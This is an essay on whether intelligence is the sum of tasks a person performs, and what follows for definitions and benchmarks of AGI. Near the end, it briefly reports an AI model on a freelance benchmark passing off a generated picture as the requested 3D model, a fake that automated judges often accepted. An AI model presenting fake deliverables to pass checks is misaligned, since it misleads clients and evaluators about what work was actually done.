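# Is Human Intelligence the Sum of the Tasks a Person Performs? The Question and Its Consequences for Artificial General Intelligence

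## The claim that intelligence is a set of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a human's, but researchers disagree about what that amounts to. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave a much-quoted definition in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares machines with people by how well they work, and does not mention reasoning, understanding or learning.

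This definition describes a kind of machine, but it also rests on several assumptions about people. "Most" makes sense only if work comes in units that someone could count or weigh. A machine can outperform a person at a piece of work only if both can do it, so it must be possible to describe the work without mentioning who does it. Humans must also have a level of performance for the machine to exceed. And because the "I" in AGI stands for intelligence, doing the work better must either be what intelligence is or be a good sign of it.

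That last assumption matters most. If a person's intelligence is just the sum of the tasks the person performs, then a machine that performs them all has that intelligence too. Otherwise, a machine could meet OpenAI's definition and still lack it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on which view is correct, and so does whether those who declared in 2026 that it had already arrived were right.

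### Tasks, performance and human level

A task is an activity with a stated goal and a way to judge success, described without reference to who does it. Booking a table for four at eight o'clock is a task. It succeeds if the restaurant has the booking, whether a diner, a secretary or a program called.

Performance is what a person or machine does on a given occasion under given conditions. Capacity is the underlying ability that performance expresses. Performance can understate capacity, as when a pupil with a fever fails a maths exam she could pass any other week, or overstate it, as when a pupil passes only because he has seen the answers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the distinction to machines in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She warns that a machine with a good score on a standardised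 human test may not be able to do what a person with the same score could do.

"Human level" means performance equal to that of a stated group of people, the reference class, on a stated set of tasks. If either part is missing, the phrase conveys very little. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. A system that outperforms the median member of that sample is very different from one that outperforms 99 per cent of it, but people might loosely call either one human-level. OpenAI's charter names no reference class beyond "humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also criticises the charter's definition for leaving unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

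### How paid work came into the definition

Researchers defined machine intelligence by tasks before the term AGI existed. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the field as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". His definition implies that humans need intelligence for these tasks but leaves open whether machines do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) connects the definition with a picture of the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs. Researchers who shared that picture expected to solve the problem of intelligence by encoding human skills as rules and human knowledge as databases. They paid little attention to learning, and until the mid-1980s AI textbooks often did not mention it.

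Chess was a favourite test case for machine intelligence. In 1958, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, recalls the remark as a lesson in humility. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but nobody could use it for another problem without reprogramming much of it.

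That same year, Mark Gubrud used the words "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes his definition, which has three parts. The systems must be at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, they must be able to gain general knowledge and reason with it, and people must be able to use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence. The third part of this definition is the only one that concerns work and the only one with a counterpart in OpenAI's charter.

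Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and others soon came up with it independently. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recalls that around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI. They thought "Real AI" was too controversial and took a suggestion from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for Goertzel. (Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001.) Neither Legg nor Goertzel knew of Gubrud's paper. The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), gave the name to a body of work that had none. It describes AGI, without tying it to any job, as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding, solving complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learning to handle problems it knew nothing about when it was built.

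Mitchell sees the new name as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue and an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everybody else.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the main passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample, taken from an American job-listing service, includes receptionist, roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, tour guide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected some colleagues to call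 the test far too difficult, and asked what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things." He also softened the test to count jobs that we *could* automate, whether or not anyone has done so, because he reasoned that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the making of buggy whips did.

Nilsson's abstract, which *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes at length, asserts that human-level AI would imply the ability to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. His employment test, the best-known test based on jobs, needs the converse, that the ability to automate the jobs implies human-level AI. One can accept the abstract's claim and doubt the converse, since a collection of separate machines might do every job on the list without any of them being much like a mind. Nilsson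 seems to have seen this problem. He argued against special-purpose systems and for "educable" ones, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

Some researchers still supported the test. Adams and colleagues treated Nilsson's goal as a pragmatic one because they considered human intelligence too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail. MIRI also leaned towards the test, and suggested drawing up a fixed list of important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass all the exams for any long list of jobs.

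OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas Nilsson's test required only acceptable performance, with all the jobs as the end point. Many later definitions also leave out physical jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper. Mitchell attributes this to robots' continued difficulty with physical objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. METR, for example, uses the term only for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level.

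### Three versions of the task view

In its strict form, the task view holds that a person's intelligence is identical to the set of tasks they can perform and how well they perform them. Many people who define AGI by tasks mean something weaker, so an objection that refutes the strict form may not apply to their view.

According to the identity version, a person's intelligence is simply what the person can do and how well. This version is open to the widest range of objections because an identity claim must hold in every case. One clear example, even an imaginary one, of full performance without intelligence would refute it, and so would two people who perform alike but differ in intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor opposes this version when she protests against reducing human intelligence to tasks. Chollet's rival definition also conflicts with it, since he defines intelligence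 as how efficiently someone acquires skills rather than the skills they already have.

The evidence version treats success on tasks as a sign of intelligence, much as a high thermometer reading is a sign of fever. Burnell and colleagues seem to take this view when they call for test items that AI systems have never seen, because success on familiar items is unlikely to be "indicative of general intelligence". The word "indicative" implies that success is evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Imaginary counterexamples do little to weaken this version, since good evidence can sometimes mislead. A reason to think that the sign works for people but fails for machines would be a more serious objection.

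Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can safely infer that ability from their play. We can't make the same inference about a program that acquired its chess skill in some other way. Davis, in a contribution published by the OECD, similarly says that the designers of human exams assume everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter note in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic items, which distinguish between people but are trivial for any computer.

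The label version uses "AGI" as a convenient word for machines that can do certain work. It makes no claim about intelligence, so someone who uses the word this way can agree with everything in the last two paragraphs. Contracts need words of this sort. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, as revised in October 2025, gave Microsoft continued special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Such a panel does not need a theory of the mind, but it does need to know which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whose performance the machine has to beat. These questions are difficult for the label version, as is the question of whether a machine that completes the listed tasks has in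 fact done the work. The label can also be criticized as a guide for research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects that putting economic value first when setting research goals is contentious on both engineering and social grounds.

In practice people switch between the versions. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a claim about intelligence, whereas the charter's definition is about work. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, also define AGI by work but write "automated" instead of the charter's "highly autonomous". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*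 (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into families and finds that two of them, one based on psychological testing and one on learning efficiency, leave open whether performing tasks on request is all that AGI requires.

### The argument in five premises

The definitions above do not state the argument needed to get from a list of completed tasks to a conclusion about intelligence. The following argument is reconstructed from their assumptions.

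1. What a person's intelligence does divides into tasks.
2. Doing the tasks one by one amounts to doing what the person does.
3. Whoever performs the tasks equally well is equally intelligent, and present performance leaves nothing out.
4. The results add up to one level.
5. Humans supply a standard for that level.

Therefore, a machine that matches the standard has human-level general intelligence.

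Nilsson's list includes receptionists. By the first premise, all the intelligent work that a receptionist at a dental practice does in a morning can be divided into tasks, such as answering calls, booking appointments, taking payments and calming a nervous patient. Someone could write down a goal and a test of success for each task.

The second premise is that these tasks add up to the whole morning's work. If one stand-in answers all the calls, another makes all the bookings, and so on down the list, then together they have done what the receptionist does.

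The third premise is that a person's intelligence consists only in how well they perform the tasks now. On this premise, two receptionists who get equally good results on every task are equally intelligent, even if they go about the work differently or one learned the job in a week and the other needed a year.

Schools rely on something like the fourth premise when they average a pupil's marks in maths, French and history into a single grade and rank pupils by it. Nilsson's fraction of jobs done is the same kind of grade.

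The fifth premise is that human beings, or some stated group of them, provide a standard for intelligence that is definite enough for a machine to meet or fall short of. A driving examiner needs the same sort of standard to pass or fail anyone, namely some idea of how a competent driver drives.

The identity version requires all five premises as they stand. Someone who treats tasks only as evidence of intelligence can use a weaker third premise, that equal performance makes equal intelligence likely, but must then accept an equally tentative conclusion. Someone who uses "AGI" purely as a label can drop the third premise. Their conclusion is that the machine does the listed work as well as the chosen people do, and it does not mention intelligence.

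## What counts as a task

The first premise is that what a person's intelligence does can be divided into tasks. Employers and economists have successfully divided mental work into tasks for more than two centuries, which makes the premise seem like common sense, but they did so to get work done cheaply or to explain wages. A list of tasks that suits those purposes may leave out much of what intelligence does.

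### From logarithms to job databases

In the 1790s France adopted decimal units, including a decimal division of the circle, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* explains how the engineer de Prony replaced them. He could not have finished in his lifetime with the usual methods. He then opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop at the chapter on the division of labour, which uses pin-making as its example, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

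He set up three groups. Four or five mathematicians did the analysis and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators used these to work out the first line of each sheet. Then seventy or eighty people, who only had to know how to add and subtract, filled in the other ninety-nine lines.

A table of squares, for example, can be extended by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and these differences always grow by 2. To get the next square, add 2 to 9 to make 11, then add 11 to 25 to make 36. Anyone can continue the table this way without knowing what a square is. The differences between logarithms follow such a pattern only approximately and over short stretches, so each sheet needed its own starting numbers.

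In under two years the workshop produced about 2,300,000 numbers. At most 1 per cent were calculated from formulae, and the rest by addition and subtraction. De Prony noticed that the workers with the "most limited intelligence" produced the most accurate sheets. Measured by the count of numbers, a machine that could only add and subtract might have done 99 per cent of the work, but it would have needed the mathematicians to provide the numbers it started from.

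Charles Babbage argued in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* that employers who divide up mental work can buy for each process "precisely that quantity of skill and knowledge which is required", and need not pay an accomplished mathematician to do simple arithmetic. Babbage was also building a calculating engine, which he expected to replace de Prony's third group altogether.

Labour economists took up the idea to solve a puzzle. They knew that industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates, but not why. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, took a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to program them.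 Their nonroutine examples included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. (Machines now do both, because they can learn from examples without anyone writing out the rules.)

Their model of the economy has one main equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers can replace routine workers, so R and C are added together, but N multiplies the result. Suppose β is one half and the economy has four units each of routine and nonroutine labour and no computers. Output is then 4. Twelve units of computing power raise it to 8, and an extra unit of nonroutine labour now adds twice as much as before. Cheap computers therefore make nonroutine workers more valuable, and many of them are graduates. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues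 found that changes in tasks could explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

That is good evidence that tasks are a useful unit for studying jobs, but it is not evidence that a machine resembles a worker because it does the worker's tasks. The economists warned against a related mistake, pointing out that cash machines had taken over many of a bank teller's functions even though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out change.

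They took their job descriptions from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an American government reference work. Its analysts described each occupation's tasks separately, and the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) reports the criticism that this left no common language for comparing jobs. A panel recommended a database in 1993, and the first working version of the *Dictionary*'s successor, O*NET, followed in 1998 with 1,122 occupations, according to *Summary Brief ONET* (2020). The Department of Labor wanted it for uses such as career guidance, job-search advice and human resource management. A careers adviser needs a recognisable and reasonably complete list of tasks, but it doesn't matter much whether the list has twenty items or fifty.

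### One job, many lists

What counts as a task matters a great deal when estimating what fraction of a job a machine can do. The National Center for O*NET Development's *Task Statements* file contains 18,797 tasks. One task for survey researchers is to conduct surveys and collect data by methods that include interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, opinion polls and literature reviews. Another is to prepare and present summaries and analyses of the data, with tables, graphs and fact sheets. At this level of detail, writing a report is one task, but someone who counted every table, graph and paragraph separately could count forty.

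The same database also groups work more coarsely, into 2,087 detailed activities or 332 intermediate ones (National Center for O*NET Development, *Data Dictionary*, 2026). The intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions" covers two detailed activities, reviewing art or design materials and studying musical compositions. A program that could analyse a score but not a stage design would therefore perform one of the two detailed activities, but perhaps not the intermediate one. The lists also change, as workers who fill in the surveys can write in missing tasks. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Occupational Task Statements*, Van Iddekinge, Tsacoumis and Donsbach (2002) recommended a standard procedure for handling these additions and for deciding which existing tasks were critical to a job.

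There is no agreed way to tell where one task stops and the next begins, which philosophers call a problem of individuation. Suppose a dental practice lists five tasks for its receptionist: answering calls, booking appointments, taking payments, sending reminders and looking after the waiting room. New software does the first four, or 80 per cent of the tasks. The receptionist thinks the list understates her work, and divides the last item into six: greeting patients, helping frail ones to a chair, calming nervous ones, keeping an eye on children, noticing when somebody looks ill, and settling arguments about who is next. The software now does only 40 per cent of the ten tasks, although neither the software nor the job has changed.

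The company that sells the software can use the same method to raise its product's score. If it divides "booking appointments" into sixteen kinds of appointment and leaves the waiting room as one task, its product does nineteen tasks out of twenty, or 95 per cent. In general, if a machine does m tasks out of n, splitting a task it cannot do into k parts changes its score from m/n to m/(n + k − 1), which approaches zero as k grows. Splitting a task it can do changes the score to (m + k − 1)/(n + k − 1), which approaches 100 per cent.

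One fix is to weight each task by the time it takes. If the waiting room takes up half of the receptionist's morning, the software does half the work on all three lists. This is a sensible way to estimate how much labour the practice could save, but much less sensible as a measure of intelligence, since most of the hours in de Prony's workshop went into adding and subtracting.

A machine that completes every task on a list can still lose its perfect score when those tasks are divided into parts, because it may complete a task without completing every part. A cash machine gets full marks if the list includes only "give customers their money", but loses some if the list also includes "verify the signature".

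None of this refutes the first premise, since a field can divide into plots even if there are many ways to draw the boundaries. But it is a problem for definitions that use a word such as "most" without listing the tasks.

### Activities that are on nobody's list

In The Hinternet's *AGI is impossible* (2025), the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can perform "any intellectual task that a human can do". Speaking Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, is one such task, and so is speaking the dialect of a village whose inhabitants may or may not count as Karakalpak speakers. Another example is a game played by five-year-old twins in the back of a car, who start calling cows "bows" because they enjoy the look on their mother's face. Smith-Ruiu sees no natural ranking that would count speaking Russian as a real task but exclude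 the twins' game. He concludes that nobody could build a machine that does everything on such a detailed list, and that any decision to stop at a coarser one is arbitrary and political.

In a follow-up for The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu accepted one correction, that defenders of AGI mean a machine that could learn any of these things, not one that already does them all. A reader, Ethan McCoy Rogers, objected in the site's comments that "a human" can mean any human in the world or a particular human with a certain level of education. The impossibility argument works only with the first meaning. A machine that spoke only standard American English could qualify under the second, because many intelligent people speak nothing else. Smith-Ruiu asked who the particular human would be, and what would happen if that person spoke only Karakalpak. Rogers guessed that the market would decide, and would probably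 pick something like an office worker who speaks a major language. Smith-Ruiu was dismayed that market demand might settle what human beings do.

I think Rogers is right about impossibility, since nobody has to match all of humanity to be as intelligent as a person.

 But his reply leaves the definition unfinished until somebody names the person.

Smith-Ruiu's second argument is that people do not mainly live by carrying out intellectual tasks. He admits that his first essay dropped the word "intellectual" halfway through, but he stands by the point. People want to make a name for themselves, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. Even a boy who wins a world competition for adding four-digit numbers is, in his description, bubbling over with nervousness and joy. This is true, but it concerns why people perform tasks. The boy wants to win, but a calculator can do the same addition without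 wanting anything.

The twins are a better example than the boy. It must be possible to describe a task without mentioning who performs it, and their game cannot be described that way. A comedian could perform the task "make a woman laugh by changing a consonant", but the twins enjoy getting a reaction from their own mother. The game also takes some intelligence, since they have to notice the effect of a sound and work out how to repeat it. So at least some intelligent activity is not a task, which is a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence is simply the performance of tasks. It matters less to someone who treats tasks as evidence of intelligence, because children who play with sounds can show the same ability in ways that a psychologist can test.

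### Work, play and price

Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, directs a related argument at OpenAI's definition. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People do many things that have no well-defined solution, that nobody could check off a list, and that have no market price.
2. Some of these things, such as playing with a child or making a work of art, are intelligent behaviour.
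3. OpenAI's definition counts only economically valuable work.
4. The definition therefore leaves out part of human intelligence, and a machine could satisfy it without having that part.

Vallor also calls the definition a "bait-and-switch" because, she says, AGI used to mean a machine equivalent to a human mind. The history is less clear, since Nilsson proposed his employment test a decade before OpenAI existed, but her argument does not depend on the history.

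The lack of a price is the easiest problem to fix. A nanny gets paid to play with a child and a parent does not, though they may play the same game, so a better definition could include unpaid activities. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note in *Unsocial Intelligence* that Morris and colleagues, who proposed a scale of levels of AGI in 2023, want benchmarks to reflect what people value beyond money, even when that is harder to measure.

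Activities that have no solution or end point are harder to classify. The point of playing hide-and-seek with a child is not to finish the game efficiently. A painter may not know what she is trying to do until the picture is half finished, so nobody could have written a test of success before she began. A defender of the premise can reply that we still tell good paintings from bad ones and good playmates from dull ones, so we could set the task "paint something good" and ask a panel to judge the results. But if that counts as a task, so does almost anything people can do well or badly. This makes the premise easier to believe but much less useful to anyone who hoped to list the tasks and grade performance on them.

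Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on "a vast array of tasks". At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked him whether people were more than fast problem-solvers, and he asked in reply whether she thought her brain was a machine. Vallor allows that the brain may perform some kind of biological computation. Even if it does, it would not follow that everything the brain does is a task, because a machine could also do things that have no stated goal.

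### Choosing the goals

Each task on a list has a set goal, but a person also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that many definitions of intelligence deliberately exclude this ability. They call the idea behind these definitions the instrumentality thesis, which holds that intelligence is a means to any ends an agent may have and that choosing ends well is a separate ability. Legg and Hutter, for instance, measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whatever the goals are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Under the thesis, the machine could be extremely intelligent even though its goal is plainly not worthwhile.

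The alternative is to count good judgement about goals as a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability could question the goals others gave it and sometimes refuse them. If such judgement is part of intelligence, a list of tasks seems bound to miss it, because whoever wrote the list has already chosen the goals.

The obvious reply is to make choosing goals a task as well. An examiner could ask a candidate what a charity should do with a million pounds, or which question a laboratory should study next, and have experienced people mark the answers. Organisations pay managers and consultants for such advice, so presumably it can be set as a task. The reply works well when the goal serves a further goal, for example when a charity wants to reduce homelessness and the candidate has to choose between building hostels and paying off rent arrears.

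It works less well when the further goal is itself in doubt. Suppose the candidate argues that the charity should give up on homelessness and close. If the marking scheme rewards only plans that reduce homelessness, she fails, even if she is right. If the examiners can reward a good argument for closing, they have no stated goal to mark against and must use the same judgement they are trying to test. Philosophy examiners already do this, so it is possible, but a high mark is then evidence of good judgement and not the same thing as having it.

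Groups face the same difficulty when they make public decisions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a way of using intelligence together, and on a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but the rules and meeting times often kept them out of the groups, so a group could choose the wrong targets and still meet all of them.

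Someone can avoid the objection by accepting the instrumentality thesis and saying that choosing ends badly is foolish or wicked but not unintelligent. Ordinary usage does not settle whether this view is right, since we call some people clever fools. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not claim to settle it either. They treat it as a question of values about whether we want machines that only serve the goals we give them or ones that can help us decide which goals to have.

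### AGI as a kind of product

The best defence of task-based definitions concedes most of these points. In 2025 Vallor compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. In *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, the science blogger 4gravitons agrees that general intelligence makes a poor scientific goal, because computers and people have many separate capabilities, such as memory and speed, and no rule of thumb is good for everything. But the blogger thinks AGI makes good sense as the name of a product, like "word processor".

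Calling a program a word processor gives people a good idea of what it is for, even though processing words is not a single scientific capacity and typewriters could do some of it before computers existed. Offices that once needed many specialised staff to produce documents now work very differently. On this account, AGI would be a machine that does a much broader set of tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone.

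This defence answers the earlier objections. Nobody has to count the tasks a word processor does, because customers can decide whether it does enough. The twins' game does not matter, because nobody would hire a machine to play it. Customers can also choose the goals. The defence suits someone who uses "AGI" only as a label for machines that do certain work, too.

However, the comparison with word processors supports less than the blogger wants. Word processors changed what secretaries did, but AGI is supposed to cover so much that human intelligence "stops being economically viable". The blogger expects one product to do this because many intellectual tasks seem to come bundled together. A word processor's tasks belong together because they all involve text. If accounting, translation and legal research also belong together, something must explain why. One possible explanation is a general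 ability, in which case the defence would rely on the idea it was meant to avoid.

This definition also doesn't support any conclusion about minds. A company that has built AGI in this sense cannot say on that ground alone that its machine is as intelligent as a person, or expect it to cope with work that nobody has tried it on. 4gravitons similarly warns against assuming that any future machine will have general intelligence, and notes that this limits what "superintelligence" could look like. And because the test is whether people use the machine instead of hiring, the answer depends on prices. If electricity became cheaper or wages rose, a machine that had not been AGI could become AGI without any change to its code.

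## Whether doing the tasks amounts to doing the work

Suppose five people cover for the dental receptionist one morning, each doing one of the five tasks on the practice's list as well as she did. According to the second premise, together they have done her work.

Then the dentist calls in sick. Someone has to decide whether to find a replacement, cancel the morning or first ring the patients who are on their way, and none of the stand-ins has that task. A patient asked three weeks ago not to see a particular hygienist again, but the person who took that call is not the one making today's booking. A stand-in is given a note to book all the overdue check-ups for Friday, a public holiday, and fills the day as instructed. A father wants to know if his daughter can eat before her sedation, and whoever answers has to realise that it is a question for the nurse. When two patients turn up for the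 same slot, someone has to apologise and sort it out.

The receptionist decided what to do next, remembered things for weeks, noticed bad instructions, asked for help and answered for the result, although no one had written any of this down. Answering for the result partly means spotting and repairing mistakes, which takes ability. It also means being someone the practice can discipline or a patient can sue, which depends on legal standing. Lacking that standing does not make a machine less intelligent, just as being unable to sign a lease does not make a twelve-year-old less clever.

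### Newman's list

Steve Newman, a software engineer, noticed that people were predicting machines that could do everything people do, though nobody in AI had described what that was. He began to describe it in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (2025), with help from a dinner group that included a senior employee of a leading AI lab, an economist and the founder of a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own). He sampled jobs with little or no physical work, from advice nurse to chief executive, and asked where the AI of the time would struggle to do them unassisted.

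One of his examples is planning a child's summer. The planner has to fit together hundreds of constraints, such as the ages each camp accepts and the dates the grandparents are away. They also have to decide whom to ask, when to chase a reply and when a guess will do. Another is a support specialist at a software company, who has to learn the common faults on the job and judge when to escalate a problem, to whom, and exactly what to ask for.

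Newman drew on such cases to identify six abilities that AI seemed to lack: managing complexity, monitoring and revising one's own plans, learning and memory, using large, messy collections of information, judgement, and creativity. The group expected learning and memory to be among the last barriers to be overcome.

None of these abilities is a task. Newman looked for what tests of AI leave out and found abilities that people use across many tasks, which is some evidence against the second premise. The evidence is weak because the list records what a few well-informed people thought AI was bad at in early 2025. They also disagreed about how serious the gaps were. Some wondered whether a model that lacked insight could make up for it by producing twenty ideas and picking the best.

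Researchers have since tested one of the gaps. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, described how models repeatedly played a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. The research group saw little evidence that the models learned from experience.

### Specified tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) measure how well AI does paid work. One is OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of specified tasks from many occupations. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes its design. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations that do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must use a client's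 request and a spreadsheet of prices to produce a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60 per cent of these comparisons and tied another 14 per cent.

More recent GDPval rankings mostly compare models with each other. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 has an Elo rating of 1866 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. On the usual formula, a 36-point lead means the higher-rated model would win about 55 per cent of the time. These ratings show which model is ahead, but not how often either matches a professional.

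The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects in 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Freelancers had already completed each project for a paying client. The AI gets the brief and the client's files and must deliver the finished product, such as a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, or an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's version.

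When the index came out in 2025, the best agent managed this for 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The best result rose sixfold in less than a year, but Fable 5 still failed about 84 per cent of projects.

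GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 per cent of GDPval's tasks but on only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. This 68-point gap may not measure what is lost when work is divided into tasks, because it could have more ordinary causes.

One reason a machine can score well on tasks and badly on projects is that a single error can spoil a whole project. A client rejects an animated advertisement if the voice is out of step with the pictures, however good the drawing is. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and a machine gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the project with probability p^10, which is about 3 per cent if p is 0.71. The ten parts are invented and real errors are not independent, but the example shows that a machine could score 71 per cent on tasks and almost nothing on projects even if it had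 any special ability needed to combine tasks, and that making fewer mistakes would then be enough to close the gap.

The two tests also cover different kinds of work. The index favours projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. GDPval's tasks mostly produce text and office documents, which suit the models better. Some of the sixfold rise is also due to better tools and more time. In the first round of the index, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

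How long a task takes people seems to affect the models' performance less than one might expect. The freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that, within the index, the models do no worse on the projects that took people longest. They cannot yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

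Neither benchmark tests much of what the five stand-ins got wrong. In both, the machine receives everything it needs in one brief and delivers its work once. It can't ask the client questions, and the client never changes their mind. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, goes a little further by hiding the relevant files among irrelevant ones, in tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers. The top score in February was 30 per cent, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. However, its makers also chose tasks that models found hard, so the low score may have little to do with the irrelevant files. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores on all three would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. They expect that workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

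The freelance projects do show part of what it means to be responsible for a result. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did. According to the Center for AI Safety, this is because a judge has to open the files in the right software to catch such a fake, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason that AI workers are.

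### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over his regular tasks to AI agents, but they failed every one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people actually do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them.

His colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no help. Staff marked the results against the standards they set for each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that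 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements.

Hong (2026) tested six models in another round, published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

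The 17-point gap is more informative than either average, because the two models score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. If doing well on separate test items amounted to doing well at work, the two should have been about equally useful in the office. With so few tasks and only one employer, a couple of unusual results could account for part of the gap. Still, the benchmark scores would have given no reason to choose the model that did better at the work.

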